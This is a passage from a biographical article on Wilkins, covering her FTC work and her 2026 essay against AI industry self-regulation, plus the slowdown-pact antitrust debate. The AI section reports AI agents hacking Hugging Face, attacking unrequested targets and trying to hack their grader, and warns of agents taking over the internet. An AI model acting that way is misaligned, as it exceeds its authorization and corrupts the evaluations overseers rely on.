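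In March 2024, the FTC reported that the government was partly to blame. Food & Power's *Infant Formula Supply Chain Was Built to Break, FTC Report Reveals* highlighted the agency's findings that public purchasing and food safety standards had encouraged consolidation. Under the federal nutrition program for low-income mothers and young children, each state normally gives one manufacturer an exclusive contract in return for discounts. This saves public money, but the winner also gains shelf space and other customers, and smaller companies may struggle to enter the state. The FTC could not fix this because the Department of Agriculture runs the nutrition program and the Food and Drug Administration sets the safety standards. Wilkins may already have left the FTC when the report appeared.

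### Technology and the AI advisers

When Wilkins arrived, the Office of Policy Planning already had four technology specialists, whom Khan had added in 2021. Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West came from the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University that studied the social effects of AI, and advised on AI. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, advised Khan on technology more broadly. The FTC described them as part of an informal AI Strategy Group that would work with the agency's chief technology officer and its policy experts.

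The four worked in the office that Wilkins took over, but Whittaker and Sylvain had titles as advisers to the chair. It is unclear how closely any of the four worked with Wilkins. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in September 2022, so she and Wilkins could have overlapped for at most about seven months.

The Roosevelt Institute says Wilkins "pushed back on" technology intermediaries that used their market power against consumers and small businesses. It doesn't name the companies or mention AI. The FTC asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023, while Wilkins worked there. In January 2024, around when she left, it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their AI partnerships. She could have worked on either project as policy planning director or chief of staff, but her role in them is unconfirmed.

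### Wilson's resignation and the charge of partisanship

Christine Wilson, by then the only Republican commissioner, announced on February 14, 2023 that she would resign. In a *Wall Street Journal* article explaining why, which The National Law Review reprinted, she accused Khan of disregarding the rule of law and gathering power in the chair's office, and senior officials of enabling Khan. Wilson didn't name Wilkins, but Wilkins ran one of Khan's main policy projects and may already have been Khan's chief of staff.

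Wilson's complaints were partly about fairness. Before joining the FTC, Khan had argued that the government should block any future acquisition by Meta, yet she refused to recuse herself when the agency reviewed one. Wilson dissented, and said the Democratic commissioners had blacked out parts of her opinion to spare Khan embarrassment. She also objected to a November 2022 policy statement that expanded what the FTC might treat as unfair competition. She wrote that it used words such as "coercive" and "exploitative" without defining them, so companies could not know in advance what was legal.

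Her examples also included the noncompete proposal, which she thought defied *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision against agencies that claim sweeping new powers under old laws. The Texas court later reached the result she wanted, but Brown based her ruling on the text and history of the FTC Act, not on that doctrine.

Wilson also cited a staff survey in which 87% of FTC employees who responded in 2020 agreed that senior officials maintained high standards of honesty and integrity. By the time of her article, the figure was 49%. A fall that steep is hard to dismiss as partisan, especially since Wilson acknowledged that many staff agreed with Khan's antitrust views. But the two figures she gave don't show how much of the decline came before Wilkins arrived in February 2022. Tony DiResta, a former head of an FTC regional office, said in *Republican FTC Member Wilson Resigning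 Over Khan Policy* (2023) that Wilson's departure would have little practical effect, but that it was rare for a minority commissioner to resign and publicly attack the majority.

Khan and the other two Democrats responded only with a short statement wishing Wilson well, according to Orrick's *Wilson to resign as FTC commissioner* (2023). Their allies at the American Economic Liberties Project defended Khan's policies in *Under Chair Khan, the FTC Is Reinstating the Rule of Law*, arguing that she was using the broad powers Congress had intended and citing the mergers she had stopped and her support for people's right to repair their own products. The piece didn't address the Meta case or the survey. The group was also hardly neutral, since Khan hired its founder, Sarah Miller, the following month.

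An op-ed by another progressive group, Revolving Door Project's *Wilson's Parting Shots Draw Attention To Her Actual Conflicts of Interest* (2023), responded to Wilson's ethics charge by accusing her of conflicts of interest. It also defended Khan's 2021 ban on staff speeches, which Wilson had called a sign of contempt for employees. According to the version in Common Dreams, the agency was short-staffed and needed employees to work on a surge of mergers. That may have been the reason for the ban, but Jen Howard's later apology to staff suggests that Wilson's complaint had some basis.

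Legal Newsline, by contrast, did name Wilkins in its complaint about like-minded hires. The outlet searched records of about 300 people hired since Khan became chair. Besides the political appointees Wilkins and Miller, it singled out a lawyer who had coauthored an article on using antitrust law against racism and another who had interned for a teachers' union. A handful of examples from 300 hires is weak evidence of a purge, and the outlet conceded that every administration tries to appoint people who share its views.

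After leaving the FTC, Wilkins said on Pitchfork Economics that she had "a tremendous amount of respect" for career staff who had given up law firm salaries for public service, and that many were excited about tougher enforcement. But she also said it would take a great deal of work to change how they had learned to think about antitrust law.

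## Work after the FTC

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, announced on April 23, 2024, that Wilkins was joining it as a senior advisor. The FTC adopted its noncompete rule the same day. The group later called her a senior fellow, so either her title changed or the group used the two titles interchangeably.

She also had a fellowship at Workshop, a workers' rights group, according to The Org, an online directory of organizations and their staff. The directory is a weak source, because in November 2025 it still listed both fellowships as current, nine months after she started a full-time job elsewhere. Both probably fell between her departure from the FTC in early 2024 and February 2025. Her role at Workshop is unknown.

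Six days after the noncompete vote, Wilkins told Axios that there was now a real focus on "using antitrust tools to support worker power in labor markets". Axios' *Workers taking center stage* (2024) presented the rule as confirmation of a strategy the government had already used against a merger. In 2021 the Justice Department sued to stop Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, arguing that authors would earn less if fewer publishers bid for their books. The department won that case in 2022, but the noncompete rule lasted only until August 2024. Her remark has proved more accurate for mergers, where enforcers have clear legal authority, than for regulation.

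### The Roosevelt Institute

On December 10, 2024, the Roosevelt Institute announced that its board had approved Wilkins as president and chief executive. She started in February 2025. Her predecessor, Felicia Wong, had run the institute for 12 years and moved to the Roosevelt Society, its new program to train people for government jobs.

The institute publishes research and argues for more public investment and a larger government role in the economy. Its programs cover corporate power, workers' economic security, taxes, climate, macroeconomics, and race and democracy, and it runs a network for students. Wilkins took over just after Donald Trump returned to the White House. She could no longer draft regulations or ask government lawyers for help, but a think tank can try to influence states, Congress and public opinion, or prepare proposals for a friendlier administration.

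When the institute announced her appointment, Wilkins blamed decades of deregulation for Americans' insecurity and said she had spent much of her career fighting corporate concentration that "robs workers and families of economic power". That slightly simplifies her career. She had worked for tenants and union members from the start, but she came to antitrust law only at the FTC.

Wilkins wrote about noncompetes for a general audience in *Employers Want to Trap You in Dead-End Jobs*, which OtherWords, a service that supplies opinion pieces to newspapers, distributed at the end of August 2025. She wrote that most Americans would call it ridiculous for an employer to ban people from taking another job, but that such bans were more common than they thought. About a week after the article came out, the FTC stopped defending its noncompete rule.

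Wilkins was still president and CEO of the Roosevelt Institute in November 2026, according to *From Election Victories to a Bold Economic Agenda*, the institute's invitation to a webinar on November 19. She and speakers from the Century Foundation, New America and Vanderbilt University were to discuss what newly elected leaders in Congress and the states could do first. The topics included childcare, corporate accountability and AI.

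### Her essay on AI companies

Wilkins published *Fear Itself: AI Anxiety Is No Excuse for Self-Regulation* on the institute's blog on September 14, 2026. Self-regulation means that an industry sets and enforces its own rules, without binding public oversight. The title borrows from Franklin Roosevelt's first inaugural address, in which he told Americans during the Depression that the only thing they had to fear was fear itself.

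She began with the events of the previous week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had resigned with a public warning. Wilkins summarized him as saying that AI developers privately think their technology could wipe out humanity in the next ten years. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon giving a shorter timeline, saying that they believe it could happen "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. Wilkins may have been thinking of Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended. He backed Coxon and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

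On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Wilkins described his plan as a set of voluntary measures that companies would take individually and together, and noted that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed it. She also mentioned an incident Amodei had cited, in which AI agents made by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

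Wilkins gave two reasons to be skeptical of the companies' safety claims. The first was that focusing on the risk of human extinction could draw attention away from more immediate harms to society. She argued that the public and lawmakers can deal with only so many problems at once. Amodei's essay partly addresses this concern, because he listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks. But his proposals were mainly about keeping AI under control, and slower progress would do little for a job applicant whom an employer's existing software has unfairly rejected.

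Her second reason was that companies can use safety as a "moat", or protection against competitors, and that this becomes easier the scarier the risk sounds. If a law required months of expensive testing before a company could release a new model, a company with billions in revenue could pay for the tests, but a start-up might not be able to. The established company would gain even if the tests were worthwhile.

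A month later, Scott Alexander, a writer on AI and psychiatry, replied to similar suspicions without naming Wilkins. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without ties to AI companies. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. He added that the companies' leaders had issued the same warnings before they had companies to protect.

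This is good evidence against the theory that the companies invented the danger to help their business. It doesn't refute Wilkins, because her argument doesn't depend on the warnings being insincere. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his company. The institute begins its summary of her essay by accepting that the risks are real.

According to that summary, she wanted public power and democratic oversight, with workers and civil society "at the table". Her years at the FTC help explain why the difference between public oversight and voluntary promises mattered to her. A public agency can require a company to hand over documents and can take it to court if it breaks the rules. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face only bad publicity. But Wilkins knew from the noncompete rule that public oversight can also fail if an agency lacks the legal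 authority it claims or gets new leaders who disagree with the policy.

### The case for coordinating

Amodei wanted a slowdown for two main reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thought that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

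He didn't think a slowdown would have helped in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can study those faults directly. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.
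2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress could go.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

A company can take the first step alone but not the second, because if it slows down by itself, it may lose customers and staff to less careful rivals and end up with little influence over how anyone builds AI. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If all the leading companies slow down together, none of them falls behind the others.

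There was also a practical argument for voluntary action. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). If Amodei was right about how little time was left, waiting for a new law could have meant doing nothing during the most dangerous period. This is a serious problem for Wilkins's position. Public oversight may be better than self-regulation, but in September 2026 it wasn't clear that the federal government would provide it.

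Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver because the second step might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival carmakers agreed to delay better engines, they would probably break this law, and good intentions would be a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court ruled that the danger of competition itself was not a defense.

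According to Huamani, Amodei thought it would help if the government mediated between the companies or at least enabled them to talk, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Government officials wouldn't have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety standards but didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin.

The officials' absence makes the waiver hard to defend against Wilkins's argument. A few companies would discuss limits that affect everyone, with less legal scrutiny than usual and perhaps nobody there to represent the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Gomez had an interest of his own because Cohere competes with these companies,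 but Cohere is also the kind of smaller rival that barriers to entry would keep out.

Opposition to the waiver crossed party lines. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, called the request "a ruse" but also offered a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

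In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. That is a reason to let someone else set the limits, even if Amodei was right about the danger.

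Amodei compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the government, which can penalize a bank that ignores them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settled and published their commitments, such checks would be "voluntarily-provided" and "company-controlled".

By November, Amodei was asking for more binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed legislation based on five principles. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could improve itself and regulate the overall pace of development. These proposals brought him closer to Wilkins's position than her description of voluntary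 measures would suggest, although a law can still protect the largest companies from competition if they have too much say in writing it.

### The lawsuit and the antitrust experts

Four days after Wilkins's essay appeared, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

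The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei made the offer in his essay and the other leaders accepted it by endorsing him. They also say that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they went ahead anyway.

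The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Several executives can say publicly that AI should slow down without promising one another anything, and a request for a waiver could equally show that Amodei wanted to stay within the law. The plaintiffs' best evidence may come from Chris Lehane, the head of policy at OpenAI, who acknowledged that his company and two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then been cooperating for weeks. But working together on safety isn't necessarily the same as agreeing to delay products. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without such an agreement.

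The plaintiffs partly agree with Wilkins. According to Huamani, they don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. But the plaintiffs put more trust in competition to make companies responsible, while the institute's summary of Wilkins's essay emphasizes democratic control.

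In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate a slowdown for safety reasons need special legal protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber published their answers without names or a vote count, so the answers are more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a poll.

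Several experts thought existing law could separate real safety work from a cartel. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh how an agreement harms competition against how it helps competition. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competitors, a point similar to Wilkins's about moats. Another wanted regulation in advance because the big developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own. A third cited the 1978 engineers' case and doubted that agencies or courts could lawfully accept less competition in exchange for more safety.

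The experts preferred that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter and the FTC with an advisory opinion. Either way, a public agency would review the companies' agreement, which is part of what Wilkins wanted, and could refuse to approve a plan that went beyond safety. But a favorable answer would protect the companies less than an exemption from Congress could, because customers could still sue.
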